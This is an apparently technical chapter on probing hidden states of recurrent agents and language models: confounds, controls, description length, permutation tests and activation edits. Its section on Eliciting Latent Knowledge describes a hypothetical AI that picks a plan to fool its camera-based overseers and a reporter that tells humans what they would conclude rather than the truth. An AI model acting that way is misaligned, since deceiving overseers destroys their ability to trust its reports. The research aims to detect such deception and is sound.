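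*Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) found that probes detected a concept even in text classifiers that did not use it. This happened whenever a correlated feature was present, and the probes' accuracy rose with the strength of the correlation.

### Elapsed time and intended actions

Many variables in control tasks change steadily over an episode, so they can be estimated from the number of steps taken. In the corridor task of Lambrechts and colleagues, the best policy walks straight to the far end. Without randomness, the agent is always 20 cells along after 20 steps, and a probe could decode its position from a network that only counted steps. Another version moves the agent in a random direction on 30% of steps. If all four directions are equally likely, an agent that always tries to go forward will be about 28 cells along after 40 steps, with a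 standard deviation of nearly 4 cells, so the step count gives only a rough position.

Lambrechts and colleagues also measured the mutual information between hidden state and belief while their agents moved partly or entirely at random. The mutual information still rose during training, though it was lower when the agents moved more randomly. This is some evidence that the networks tracked more than time, since the step count is a poor predictor of a randomly moving agent's location. Two unrelated quantities that both drift slowly can also correlate by chance, and ruling this out requires separate controls.

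The agent's next action is a more dangerous confound. Suppose a robot brakes whenever a person is within two metres, and an engineer trains a probe to warn the operator when a person is that close. In the training data, "person close" and "about to brake" always have the same label. If the probe has learned to read whether the robot is about to brake, it will miss the people the robot fails to detect, which is when the operator most needs the warning.

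In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) created this ambiguity on purpose in transformer language models. They fine-tuned the models to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to make a systematic error when it contained Bob. In an addition task, for example, the models learned to accept a sum for Bob only if its first digit was one too high. The researchers trained linear probes on Alice prompts, where the correct answer and the model's output agree, and tested them on Bob prompts, where the two can differ.

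Probes on the middle layers mostly followed the correct answer, while probes on later layers sometimes followed the model's output. In the hardest test, probes were trained on easy Alice questions and tested on hard Bob questions. The best method had an AUROC of 0.79, where AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen true case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen false one. Probes that had learned Bob's errors scored 0.53, and probes trained and tested on Alice prompts scored 0.87, so the best method recovered about three-quarters of the difference between those two scores.

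These results suggest probing a recurrent agent some way before its action layer, which means the lower LSTM in an agent with two. In an agent with a single LSTM, the hidden state feeds the action layer directly, so the data have to separate whether a person is close from whether the robot brakes. They should include steps where the robot brakes for another reason, such as a red light, and steps where it drives on although a person is close.

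### "Black" and "mine"

A probe can also go wrong because its labels use a different frame of reference from the network. The best-known case is Othello-GPT, a transformer trained to predict legal moves from lists of earlier moves. In the board game Othello, one player places black discs and the other white, taking turns and flipping any of the opponent's discs that they enclose in a line. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) found that nonlinear probes could recover the board from the network's activations while linear probes did poorly, so the network seemed to store the board nonlinearly.

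In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) changed the labels instead of the probe. Othello-GPT predicts both players' moves, so they labelled each disc "mine" or "yours" from the viewpoint of the player about to move. The table gives each probe's accuracy in its best layer.

| Probe | Labels | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
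| Linear | Black, white, empty | 75.0% |
| Nonlinear | Black, white, empty | 98.7% |
| Linear | Mine, yours, empty | 99.6% |

A little algebra explains the gap. For an occupied square, let m be 1 if the disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let s be 1 when Black is about to move and −1 when White is. If c is 1 for a black disc and −1 for a white one, then

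c = m × s

When all four combinations of m and s are equally common, c is uncorrelated with both m and s, so a linear probe cannot recover colour from them even if the network stores both perfectly. The linear probe's 75% accuracy is roughly what it would score by recognising empty squares and guessing the colour of every disc. Discs cover about 53% of the board on average over a game, so that strategy would score 47% plus half of 53%, or about 73%. The nonlinear probe probably multiplied m and s itself.

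*Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) found the same linear code for "mine" and "yours". Probe accuracy rose from 90.8% in the first layer to 99.5% in the last. Nanda and colleagues also confirmed this code with causal edits to the activations.

In Othello-GPT, the wrong frame of reference made a simple representation look complicated. A wrong frame can also lead researchers to misname the variable a probe reads. On steps where Black is about to move, "black" and "mine" are the same label. A linear probe trained only on those steps would be almost perfect on them, but would get the colour of nearly every disc wrong when White was about to move. The same problem arises if a robot always faces east during recording, because an object two metres to the east is also two metres ahead. If the probe has learned "ahead" and the robot turns round, the probe will decode an object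 to the west as being to the east. The recordings should therefore cover many headings.

### Late and wrong labels

The labels can describe the wrong variable. If position labels arrive one step late, a probe on the two-unit network can fit them with an R² of 1 by using the weights (0, 1), which read the previous position. The weights (1, 0) fit on-time labels equally well, so comparing scores at different time shifts doesn't reveal the delay. Researchers can align the clocks of the robot's camera and the motion-capture system using an event that both record, such as a sharp knock.

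A probe learns systematic errors in its labels. Suppose a wheel sensor provides the speed labels for a robot. On a slippery floor, the wheels may spin at 1 metre per second while the robot barely moves. If the hidden state contains both wheel speed and true speed, the probe learns to read wheel speed, because that matches the labels. A probe that read true speed would score worse on any test that uses the same sensor. Independent random errors do less harm. They lower the measured score, but their effect on what the probe learns averages out over enough data.

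### What is true and what the agent can believe

A probe with perfect labels still can't read the truth directly, because it has access only to the hidden state. For a given hidden state h and probe output g, the expected squared error is

E[(y − g)² | h] = Var(y | h) + (E[y | h] − g)²

The probe can reduce only the last term, so its best output is the mean of y over all steps with that hidden state. It therefore outputs a point between places that the agent can't tell apart, as in the I-shaped maze. If two identical rooms are at 0 and 10 metres, it outputs 5 metres when both are equally common in the data, and 2 metres when the agent is in the room at 0 metres 80% of the time.

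These frequencies come from the recorded episodes, but the agent may act on different probabilities. It might always behave as if it were in the first room, even though it is in the second room half the time. The probe would still output 5 metres, because training on the true position makes it correct for the agent's mistakes, as with the prism glasses.

Researchers can test whether a hidden state encodes what the agent's history supports by comparing it with the belief itself. Lambrechts and colleagues could calculate the belief exactly in the corridor task. In another task, the agent crosses a mountain using only noisy readings of its altitude. Exact calculation is intractable there, so they used a particle filter, a program that maintains a set of possible positions, moves them with each action, and gives more weight to those that fit the latest reading. In a harder version, the agent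 also didn't know which way it was facing. Agents whose hidden states carried more information about the belief generally earned more reward, and reward rose sharply between 2.5 and 4.5 bits. But this belief is what an ideal observer would infer, and a network's own estimate may be worse.

An agent's belief differs most clearly from the truth when the evidence is misleading. If a researcher swaps the opening clue about which way to turn in a test episode of the corridor task, the hidden state should encode the wrong direction, and a good probe should decode that direction. The probe's output counts as an error when scored against the true label, even though it accurately reflects the agent's belief. It would mislead an operator who wants to know where the goal is, but it would give an engineer a likely explanation for the wrong turn.

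### Labels from people

When people label video, they can judge only what the camera shows, so their mistakes are often systematic. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes what this could mean for AI systems that have more information than the people who train them. The problem is usually called ELK.

In one thought experiment, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault. A predictor network takes camera images and a proposed sequence of actions and predicts what the camera will show. The system then searches for actions whose predicted video looks good to people. It might choose a plan in which a thief takes the diamond and puts a screen in front of the camera that shows a picture of it. To predict that video correctly, the network has to take the screen into account. Its internal state therefore contains information about the theft that isn't visible in the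 video.

Christiano and colleagues describe a probe they call a reporter, an extra output head that uses the predictor's internal state to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" People label the training cases where they are confident of the answer. Two different kinds of reporter can fit these labels. A direct translator reads the diamond's location from the predictor's state, while a human simulator predicts what a person would conclude from the video. They disagree only when the video is misleading, and people can't label those cases correctly. If some of those cases are mislabeled and included in the training data, the human simulator fits the labels better than the direct translator.

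This is the velocity problem on a larger scale. Two functions agree on every training case, so something other than the labels determines which one is learned. In the velocity example, it was the penalty on large weights. For a reporter, it depends on which solution gradient descent finds, and there is no general argument that this will be the direct translator. A linear probe is far too small to simulate human reasoning, but if the network already represents "The camera will show a diamond", the probe can reproduce most people's answers by reading that one variable.

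#### Proposed solutions

Christiano and colleagues considered several remedies and found a possible failure for each. One remedy takes labels from the person who operated the vault, who knows which trick they used, rather than from someone watching the video. This penalises a reporter that copies the viewer's judgement. But a reporter could still make the best possible inferences using only human concepts, and miss a trick that no person would understand. Another remedy penalises complex or slow reporters, but simulating a person may be simpler or faster than translating the predictor's state. In the worst case, the predictor may have no variable that corresponds neatly to "the diamond", a problem Christiano and colleagues call ontology mismatch.

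The Alignment Research Center, a research group on AI alignment, then offered prizes for better ideas. Its *ELK prize results* describes 197 proposals and the objections to the main kinds. One proposal was to reward a reporter for giving different answers in situations that look the same on camera, since a human simulator can't tell them apart. But a reporter could earn this reward by using the predictor's state as a source of random numbers. Another was to require that a small change in the predictor's state never changes the answer much. This would penalise an honest reporter if the predictor stores facts as sentences, where inserting "not" is a small change that reverses the meaning. The organisation wanted a method that works even in the worst case, so these objections show only that a method could fail, not that it would fail on a typical network.

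Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) formalise part of the argument in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They distinguish truthful answers, which are correct, from honest ones, which give whatever value is most probable according to the system's own model of the world. They study training that rewards answers an evaluator judges to be correct. If the evaluator makes mistakes in a learnable pattern, every optimal system will predict the evaluator's judgements instead of answering honestly. Even if the evaluator makes no mistakes during training, training may still produce a system that predicts its judgements if the evaluator would make mistakes elsewhere and the training method does not favour some equally capable systems over others.

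The theorem for a perfect evaluator shows that this outcome is possible, not that it is likely. It also doesn't rule out methods that use a network's internals or favour one kind of solution. Linear probes do both, but the theorem gives no reason to expect them to succeed. Friedl and colleagues also assume that the system and its developers describe the world with the same variables, which excludes ontology mismatch.

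The experimental results are more encouraging. Mallen and colleagues' probes usually recovered correct answers that the models had learned not to give. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) also found that probes for truth in language models generalised reasonably well from limited labels, and describes them as promising for ELK. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) instead proposes telling a language model during training how good its evaluator is, then telling it afterwards that its evaluator is ideal. But researchers can only score these methods on questions whose answers they know, and ELK is mainly about answers nobody can check.

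#### When the true values are available

World-state variables in a simulator are an easier case because the program records their true values whatever the camera shows. Christiano and colleagues agree that true labels would favour the direct translator over the human simulator if the training data included cases that fool people. The researcher needs to include such cases deliberately, because "diamond present" and "diamond visible" have identical labels if the camera works in every training episode.

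A researcher can therefore run a small version of the vault experiment. For each episode, they record both where the diamond is and what a person concludes from the video. They train the probe on episodes where the two agree and test it on episodes with a blocked or altered camera. If the readings follow the person's conclusions, the probe has learned the wrong variable, and the researcher can add some of the altered episodes to the training set. A further test should use a new kind of camera failure, since the probe may have learned only to recognise the old one.

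The choice of labels matters in more ordinary settings too. Kim and colleagues used an infrared camera to label the data in their wax experiments. If a person had labelled the colour video instead, the classifier might have learned to detect wax that looked hot, whether or not it was.

### Testing rival variables

The same kind of comparison works for other suspected confounds. It is best to start before fitting any probe, by checking how well the rival variable predicts the label without the network. In the original velocity data, position predicts velocity with an R² of 1, so no probe score on those data can be evidence that the network encodes velocity. The next step is to record episodes in which the two variables come apart, and fit the probe's reading as a weighted sum of both:

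reading = α × velocity + β × position + constant

A good velocity probe has an α near 1 and a β near 0. The faulty probe has an α of −0.025 and a β of 0.512, which shows that it reads position. This test is also worth running for elapsed time, the next action, the same quantity in another frame of reference, and the raw sensor reading.

Researchers can also fit a separate probe to each rival variable, as Hupkes and colleagues did. They trained GRUs with 15 hidden units to read arithmetic expressions such as (5 − ((2 − 3) + 7)) one symbol at a time and output the answer at the end. The training expressions contained up to seven numbers, and the best networks also did well on longer ones.

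There are at least two ways to do this calculation. A recursive strategy works out the value inside the current bracket and stores the unfinished outer results for later. A cumulative strategy keeps one running total for the whole expression and tracks whether the surrounding minus signs mean the next number should be added or subtracted. The table shows both strategies applied to the example.

| Last symbol read | Recursive value | Cumulative total |
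|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | −1 | 6 |
| 7 | 6 | −1 |
| Final bracket | −1 | −1 |

The recursive and cumulative strategies give the same final answer, so a network's accuracy on the task can't reveal which one it uses, but the intermediate values can. Hupkes and colleagues trained one linear probe to predict the recursive values from the best GRU's hidden states, and another to predict the cumulative totals. On 5,000 expressions with nine numbers, the correlation between predicted and true values was 0.52 for the recursive strategy and 0.95 for the cumulative one. Some of the 0.52 may come from steps where the two strategies give similar values. Another probe predicted whether the cumulative strategy would add or subtract next, with at least 98% accuracy for expressions of up to five numbers and 93% for nine.

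The comparison makes it much less plausible that the network used a fully recursive strategy, although a correlation of 0.52 might have looked like modest support if Hupkes and colleagues had tested only that strategy. The cumulative strategy didn't fit perfectly either. Its probe did very well when the brackets opened at the start of an expression, as in ((5 − 2) − 3), but poorly when they clustered at the end, as in (5 − (2 − 3)). The probe's readings also changed gradually at every symbol, whereas the true total jumps at each number and stays constant in between. Hupkes and colleagues conclude that the network only roughly follows the cumulative strategy and probably combines information more gradually.

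Comparing rival variables can't reveal one that nobody thought to include. Here, the comparison may have missed the network's running estimate of the final answer. The numbers run from −10 to 10, so if they are all equally likely, those still to come contribute zero on average, whether they are added or subtracted. The expected final answer then equals the cumulative total. A probe can't distinguish the two on these expressions, but it could if the researchers trained a new network on numbers whose average isn't zero.

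## Controls that show where the decoded information comes from

A probe can decode a variable accurately even if the network never learned to represent it. An untrained recurrent network already stores information about recent inputs, a flexible probe can compute something the network doesn't, and two slowly changing quantities can correlate by chance. Researchers test these explanations by refitting the probe after removing, for example, the network's training or the true labels.

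### Untrained networks

*Reservoir memory machines* (2020) describes echo-state networks as having the same update as the simple recurrent network, except that the weight matrices keep their random starting values. Engineers train only a linear readout, which is a linear probe. *A Survey on Reservoir Computing and its Interdisciplinary Applications* (2023) explains that this works well enough for many tasks if the network's dynamics are rich. In *Towards a Comprehensive Theory of Reservoir Computing* (2025), linear regression on the state of such a network, with its random weights, recovers the input from a chosen number of steps ago.

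Two untrained units are enough to decode velocity. Suppose each unit receives the position x_t and keeps a fixed share of its old value:

a_t = 0.5 a_{t-1} + x_t

b_t = 0.2 b_{t-1} + x_t

After an agent has moved at a steady velocity v for a while, with steps of 0.1 seconds, the weighted sums of its past positions are a = 2x − 0.2v and b = 1.25x − 0.03125v. The position terms cancel in 1.6b − a, leaving 0.15v, so a linear probe with weights of about −6.67 on a and 10.67 on b recovers the velocity exactly. A linear probe could also do this with any other pair of different shares between 0 and 1. When the velocity changes, the probe's output is a weighted average of recent velocities.

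A probe's good velocity score is evidence of learning only if it beats the score from the same network with random weights. The untrained network should receive the same observations as the trained one, as in the floor-plan experiment of Wijmans and colleagues, because an untrained agent left to act on its own would choose different actions and see different things. This baseline can change the conclusion, as in Zahorodnii's Flappy Bird models, where the unsupervised features beat it only with joint training.

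The baseline is strong for recent inputs but weak for old ones. In an echo-state network, the influence of past inputs has to fade, and the number of units limits how far back its memory reaches. A random network would probably have lost the clue about which way to turn by the end of a long corridor, so decoding that clue from a trained agent is much better evidence of learning than decoding velocity. The baseline also depends on the scale of the random weights. If the shares above were 0.01 and 0.02, the previous position would barely register, and a little noise would hide the velocity. The fairest approach is to try several scales and report the best result.

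Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, compared trained and untrained versions of ELMo, a language model built from LSTMs. A linear probe on the second LSTM layer identified words' parts of speech with 96.6% accuracy when the LSTM was trained and 96.3% when it was untrained. The untrained LSTM still received ELMo's trained word vectors, so the comparison isolates what training the LSTM layers added. Researchers who probe an agent that sees images can likewise randomise the recurrent part alone, to measure what training that part added, or randomise the image encoder too, to measure what training both added.

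Two probes can reach the same accuracy by using different information, so Hewitt and Liang reject the conclusion that ELMo's second layer learned almost nothing about parts of speech.

### Probes on the observations

A probe on the current observation x_t shows whether the label is visible in the input. If it scores as well as the probe on the hidden state h_t, the network's memory is not needed to explain the result. The comparison probe that Bush and colleagues fitted to the raw Sokoban board is a control of this kind. A probe on a window of observations, (x_t, x_{t-1}, …, x_{t-k}), shows what the probe could compute on its own from recent inputs.

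A network can't beat this baseline if the window covers the whole history and the probe is strong enough, because the hidden state can't contain more information about the label than the history does. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel et al., 2020) similarly proves that the activations of BERT, a transformer language model, contain no more information about a sentence's grammar than the sentence itself does. A recurrent network can still add information from before the window, or put the information in a format the probe can decode more easily.

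Fitting linear and multilayer probes to both the observations and the hidden state helps to show where the decoded information comes from. If only a multilayer probe succeeds on the observations but a linear probe succeeds on the hidden state, as with the blind agent's collisions, the network must have done some of the calculation.

Pimentel and colleagues define a representation's gain as the information it carries about a label minus the information in a control, which is a simplified version of the representation. Their control kept each word's identity but dropped its context. For parts of speech, they found a positive gain for BERT in only five of eleven languages. For grammatical relations between words, BERT contained at most 12% more information than the control. Much of what earlier probes had found was available from the words alone. For an agent, the corresponding gain is the information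 in h_t minus the information in x_t, which can be negative if the network has discarded part of the current observation.

A weak baseline can make a probe seem more informative than it is. In *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (2025), linear decoders decoded recurrent agents' positions 50 to 100 steps in the past or future more accurately than a chance level based on the agents' average displacement. If that chance level is the typical distance between an agent's current position and its past or future position, it is easy to beat at long delays. Once the two positions are nearly independent, the mean squared distance between them is about twice the variance of position, while a probe that always guesses the average position has a mean squared error equal to the variance. A better baseline would predict the past or future position from the agent's current position and velocity.

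### Shuffled labels and control tasks

Shuffling the labels breaks every link between them and the hidden states. A probe that still does well on held-out data has found a fault in the procedure, such as test labels that leaked into training. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) repeats the shuffle ten times, averages the errors, and reports

error reduction = 1 − (probe error / control error)

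With squared error, the best guess for a shuffled label is the mean, so the reduction in error relative to a control probe trained on shuffled labels is close to R² unless the control overfits. Overfitting raises the control's error, which inflates the real probe's score. If the real probe's error is half the variance of the labels and the control's is 1.3 times the variance, the error reduction is 0.62, although R² is only 0.5.

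Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider use the same control, which receives the simulator's true state as input, for every world model. This puts the models on a common scale, but it can't show how easily a probe overfits a particular model's latent vector, which is far longer than the true state.

Beating shuffled labels is a low bar, because nothing a probe memorises about them helps on new data. Hewitt and Liang designed a harder test, which they call a control task. They gave each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and used it wherever the word appeared, so "dog" might always count as an adverb. The rule holds in the test text too, but a probe can learn it only by recognising each word and memorising its label. They define

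selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

The table gives their results for ELMo's first LSTM layer, in percent.

| Probe | Part of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large multilayer probe could learn an arbitrary label for almost every word, so its 97.3% accuracy is poor evidence that ELMo encodes grammar. Shrinking its hidden layer to ten units barely reduced its accuracy and made it far more selective. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, was the most popular way to restrain such probes, but it did not reliably help.

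Selectivity also explains the result for the untrained LSTM. The linear probe's selectivity was 20.6 on that network, compared with 31.4 on ELMo's second layer. Word identities were harder to read from the trained layer, yet the probe was just as accurate. It must therefore have relied on something other than recognising words.

Controls that assign random labels to words can be adapted to places in an agent's world. Suppose a probe decodes whether the agent is in a corridor or a room, and every episode takes place in the same maze. The probe could score well by identifying each cell and memorising its label. One can test for this by giving each cell a random label and refitting the probe. If the probe does almost as well, the original score doesn't show that the network distinguishes corridors from rooms.

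Time steps can play the same role. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) fits probes in transformer language models to predict whether copying in a hidden state from a chain of written reasoning will produce a correct answer. Earlier positions succeed more often, so a probe could score well by recognising the position. One control gives all states at a position the same random label. A second shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, which keeps the effect of position but removes any other link between states and labels. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat the second control, by an average AUROC of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for the other. The same shuffle would work for probes of an agent's location when that location can be guessed from the number of steps.

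*Probing via Prompting* (2022) raises a good objection to control tasks. Its method, which obtains labels by prompting the language model, scored 74.48% on the control task and would have ranked as the worst probe tested by selectivity. Other experiments in the paper suggested the opposite. The paper's explanation is that random labels don't prevent a representation from containing what the control task needs. If the activations make each word easy to recognise, a modest probe can do well on the control task. Control accuracy therefore depends on both the probe and the network.

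A probe can be highly selective without decoding the intended property, so Barez and colleagues go too far in taking high selectivity as a sign that the representation encodes that property. For example, the linear probe that used position instead of velocity could not have learned random labels, so it would have been highly selective.

### Description length

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, replace accuracy with a measure of the effort needed to achieve it. Suppose Alice and Bob both have the hidden states, but only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. If a probe gives the true label a probability p, an efficient code uses −log₂ p bits for it, so confident correct predictions take few bits. But Alice must also send Bob the probe, and a complicated probe takes more bits to send.

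Their online code avoids sending the probe. Alice sends the first t_1 labels with no compression, which takes log₂ K bits each for K classes. Both then train the same probe on those labels, and she uses it to encode the next block. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue. The total is

L = t_1 log₂ K − Σ_i log₂ p_i(labels in block i + 1 | their hidden states)

where p_i is the probe trained on the first i blocks.

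Suppose the label is whether a door is open, and Alice sends one label from each of 1,600 episodes, in blocks that end at 100, 200, 400, 800 and 1,600. For network A, the probe gives the true label a probability of 0.9 once it has 100 examples, so Alice needs 100 + 1,500 × 0.152, or 328 bits. For network B, the probability is 0.5 until the probe has 400 examples, 0.7 until it has 800, and 0.9 after that, so Alice needs 727 bits. The final probes are equally good, but the door's state is much easier to learn from network A.

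Voita and Titov repeated Hewitt and Liang's experiment with a large multilayer probe. On ELMo's word vectors, below the LSTM layers, the probe was more accurate on the random labels (96.3%) than on real parts of speech (93.7%). The description length was shorter for the real parts of speech, as it should be, at 173 kilobits compared with 302 for the random labels. Accuracy gave the wrong order for eight of the ten probe designs, and description length for none.

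Description length also separated trained from random weights more clearly than accuracy did. In another part-of-speech experiment, accuracy was 97.8% for ELMo's first LSTM layer and 95.7% when random matrices replaced the weights above the word vectors. The description length was about 50% greater for the random version. *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (2025) still uses description-length probes.

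When an online code is computed for a recurrent agent, each block of data should consist of whole episodes. If one long episode were split into consecutive blocks, each new block would begin with a near-copy of the previous block's last step, and almost any slowly changing variable would look easy to decode. A short code also doesn't prove that the probe reads the intended variable, since a confound may be very easy to learn.

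### Simple probes or the best available

These measures are part of a dispute about how powerful a probe should be. Supporters of simple probes worry that a powerful one will learn the task itself. For example, Hewitt and Liang's multilayer probe often labelled "Systems" in a company name as a plural proper noun, although the correct label was singular. Their linear probe made this mistake much less often. Hewitt and Liang suspect that the multilayer probe detected "ends like a plural" and "is part of a name" separately and combined them. If so, the probe's extra capacity produced a category that the network's activations didn't contain.

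Pimentel and colleagues argue for always using the most accurate probe, however complex. They treat probing as a way to estimate the mutual information between the activations and the label, using the same lower bound that Kim and colleagues used for the wax images. A more accurate probe raises this bound, so deliberately weakening the probe makes the estimate worse. They see no difference between a probe that learns the task and a representation that encodes the answer, because a probe can't create information about the label that its input lacks.

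That argument is correct about information, but their theorem also implies that the raw sentence contains at least as much information as BERT's representation of it. Likewise, a robot's full record of camera images contains at least as much information as its hidden state. If information were all that mattered, there would be little reason to probe a network. Pimentel and colleagues acknowledge this and call for a more formal definition of how easily information can be extracted.

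*Pareto Probing* (2020) takes a middle position and treats the choice of probe as a trade-off between accuracy and simplicity. This suits work on agents because the right probe depends on its purpose. An operator who wants to know an agent's speed needs whichever probe is most accurate under the conditions of use, while an engineer who wants to know what information the next layer can use needs a probe about as simple as that layer. Reporting accuracy for the whole range of probes, from linear to large, serves both. Hewitt and Liang's results also give a reason to test more than linear probes, since their multilayer probe reached 92.3% on grammatical relations while their simplest one reached 89.0%.

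### Chance correlation between slow signals

In 2021, the neuroscientist Guido Meijer reported, as a joke with a serious point, that 70% of neurons in the mouse brain correlated with the price of cryptocurrency (*Nonsense correlations and how to avoid them*, The Transmitter). Both the price and the neurons' activity drift slowly, and two unrelated slow signals often rise and fall together for a while. Standard significance tests count the same coincidence hundreds of times because they treat each time step as independent evidence.

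In *Nonsense correlations in neuroscience*, Harris (2020) simulated ten slowly drifting neurons over 200 trials, along with an unrelated behavioural variable. He used linear regression to predict the variable from the neurons, and the usual test wrongly found a significant relationship in all 1,000 simulations.

Testing on held-out data from the same recording didn't solve the problem. The table shows how often predictions from the unrelated neurons still beat predictions made without them.

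| How the recording was split | Variable that switches between two values | Drifting variable |
|---|---|---|
| Random time points | 100% | 100% |
| Continuous blocks | 54% | 92% |
| Training only on earlier blocks | 1% | 61% |

Random splits fail because nearly every test point has a close copy in the training set. Splitting a recording into contiguous blocks also fails, because a slow trend in one block often continues into the next. Splitting by episode is much safer, since two drifting signals that happen to match in one episode are unlikely to match in another. But the match will recur if both signals follow the same course in every episode, as the step count and the agent's position do in the corridor without random moves.

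#### Labels from another episode

Harris's session permutation test deals with both problems. For a probe, the procedure is to compute its readings for each test episode and compare them first with that episode's labels, then with labels from another episode at the same time steps. If E(e, e′) is the error of the readings from episode e against the labels from episode e′, the test compares

Σ_e E(e, e) with Σ_e E(e, π(e))

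for many reorderings π of the episodes. The p-value is the share of all orderings, including the true one, with an error at least as low as the true one's. Harris recommends at least five recordings, which can be ordered in 120 ways.

In the corridor with random moves, the agent's position after 40 steps varied between episodes with a standard deviation of nearly 4 cells. A probe that only counts steps is off by about 4 cells whether it is scored against its own episode's labels or another's. A probe that reads the true position has no error against its own episode's labels and a typical error of about 5.7 cells (√2 × 4) against another's. In the corridor without random moves, swapping the labels changes nothing, so those data can't show that the network tracks position.

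The episodes need to come from the same conditions and be the same length, or be trimmed to match. If a sensor deteriorates over a day of recording while the robot's battery runs down, hidden states from late in the day will match labels from late in the day for that reason alone. The test also can't separate variables that change together within an episode. The faulty velocity probe would pass, because the positions it reads match velocities from the same episode better than velocities from another.

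#### Variables the experimenter controls

An even better test is possible when the experimenter sets a variable at random. Suppose a simulator opens and closes a door at random times that don't depend on the agent. The experimenter can generate 999 more door histories by the same rule, fit a new probe to each using the real hidden states, and compare their scores with the true history's score. If ten of the generated histories score at least as well as the true one, the p-value is 11/1,000. Harris calls the generated histories pseudosessions and found this method the most reliable of those he tested. It doesn't work for an agent's position, because that depends on the agent's own actions.

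A robot that runs continuously has no episodes to swap, but one can shift its hidden states in time relative to the labels, as long as one of the two series is stationary, meaning that its statistics don't depend on when the recording started. *A Shift Test for Independence in Generic Time Series* (2020) sets out the theory. In Harris's version, the result is significant at the 5% level only if the unshifted data predict better than all 38 shifts of up to 19 steps in either direction. The test gave false alarms in fewer than 3% of simulations and detected a real link to the drifting variable in 89%. It isn't safe to keep all the data by moving the end of the recording to its beginning, because this creates a sudden jump that makes the shifted data predict worse, so the real data look better than they should.

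### New policies, layouts and networks

A probe that passes every test on one set of recordings can still fail on another, so researchers should apply the same frozen probe to episodes from a new policy. Refitting the probe is also useful, but it only tests whether the hidden state still contains the variable. The faulty velocity probe failed on random pushes, but a refitted one would succeed, so refitting alone would not reveal the fault. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider found a gap in velocity decoding between models trained on images and models trained on the true state, and the gap also appeared on episodes from the models' own controllers.

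Some labels depend on the agent's policy. Bush and colleagues used labels that describe where the agent will go next, so they recorded new training and test sets for each stage of the agent's training that they probed. Labels from an earlier stage would have described where the agent went under its earlier policy.

Testing a probe on new layouts can reveal whether it has memorised a map. In a fixed maze, the hidden state might identify the agent's cell, and the probe can memorise the distance from each cell to the nearest wall. Those distances don't carry over to a new maze, so the probe's accuracy falls. Accuracy may also fall because the network itself doesn't cope with unfamiliar mazes. Checking whether the agent still performs well in the new mazes helps to distinguish the two causes.

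A claim about what training produces requires repeating the whole procedure with several networks trained from different random weights, because even a thousand episodes from one network are evidence about only one training run. If training made no difference, four trained networks would all score above four untrained ones by chance only once in 70 times. With two of each, this would happen once in six times. The probe's random seed can also matter when scores are close. Voita and Titov found that ELMo's first LSTM layer scored 97.48% and the second 97.31% with one seed, but 97.38% and 97.48% with another.

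The table matches each control with the error it can catch.

| Control | Error it catches |
|---|---|
| Untrained network on the same observations | Crediting training with memory that random weights provide |
| Probe on the current observation | Crediting memory with something the agent can see now |
| Probe on a window of observations | Crediting the network with a calculation the probe can do |
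| Shuffled labels | Leaked test labels and other faults in the procedure |
| Random label for each place or time step | Memorising labels one place or step at a time |
| Description length | Treating equal accuracies as equal when one takes far more data or a larger probe |
| Split by episode | Recognising near-copies of training steps |
| Labels from another episode | Reading elapsed time, or a chance match between slow signals |
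| Randomly regenerated labels | A chance match with a variable the experimenter controls |
| Frozen probe on a new policy | Reading a confound that the old policy created |
| New layouts | Memorising a map |
| Several trained networks | Mistaking a quirk of one training run for a general result |

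## Editing the hidden state to test whether the network uses the variable

A probe can pass all these controls and still read a variable that has no effect on what the network does. Researchers test for an effect with an intervention, in which they change the hidden state so that the probe reads a different value, then let the network continue and watch its behaviour. If an edit makes a robot's hidden state encode a wall half a metre closer and the robot then turns half a metre earlier, its steering depends on the encoded position.

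### The smallest edit

Many hidden states give the same reading, so it makes sense to choose the one closest to the original. For a linear probe, that means minimising ‖h′ − h‖² subject to w·h′ + b = target. Moving h at right angles to w doesn't alter the reading and only makes the edit larger, so the best edit has the form h′ = h + c·w for some number c. Putting this into the constraint and solving for c gives

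h′ = h + (target − w·h − b) w / ‖w‖²

In the two-unit network that stores the current and previous positions, take h = (1.00, 0.97) and the velocity probe w = (10, −10), which reads 0.3 metres per second. To make it read zero, note that ‖w‖² = 200:

h′ = (1.00, 0.97) − 0.3 × (10, −10)/200 = (0.985, 0.985)

The probe now reads zero, but the edit also moved the stored current position by 1.5 centimetres. If the agent then behaves differently, the cause could be the new velocity or the new position.

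One remedy is to hold other readings fixed. Stack the weight vectors of several probes as the rows of a matrix W, their constants in a vector b and the desired readings in a vector y. If no row is a combination of the others, the smallest edit that satisfies them all is

h′ = h + Wᵀ(WWᵀ)⁻¹(y − Wh − b)

Setting the velocity probe to 0 while holding a position probe, (1, 0), at 1.00 gives the hidden state (1.00, 1.00). The edit is about 40% larger than before but leaves the position unchanged. Holding other probes fixed protects only the variables that the researcher thought to probe.

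### What the recurrence does to an edit

The network computes its next hidden state from the edited one. Suppose the agent really is moving at 0.3 metres per second, so its next true position is 1.03. The update copies the first unit's edited value into the second unit and stores 1.03 in the first.

| Moment | Hidden state | Velocity reading (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Before the edit | (1.00, 0.97) | 0.30 |
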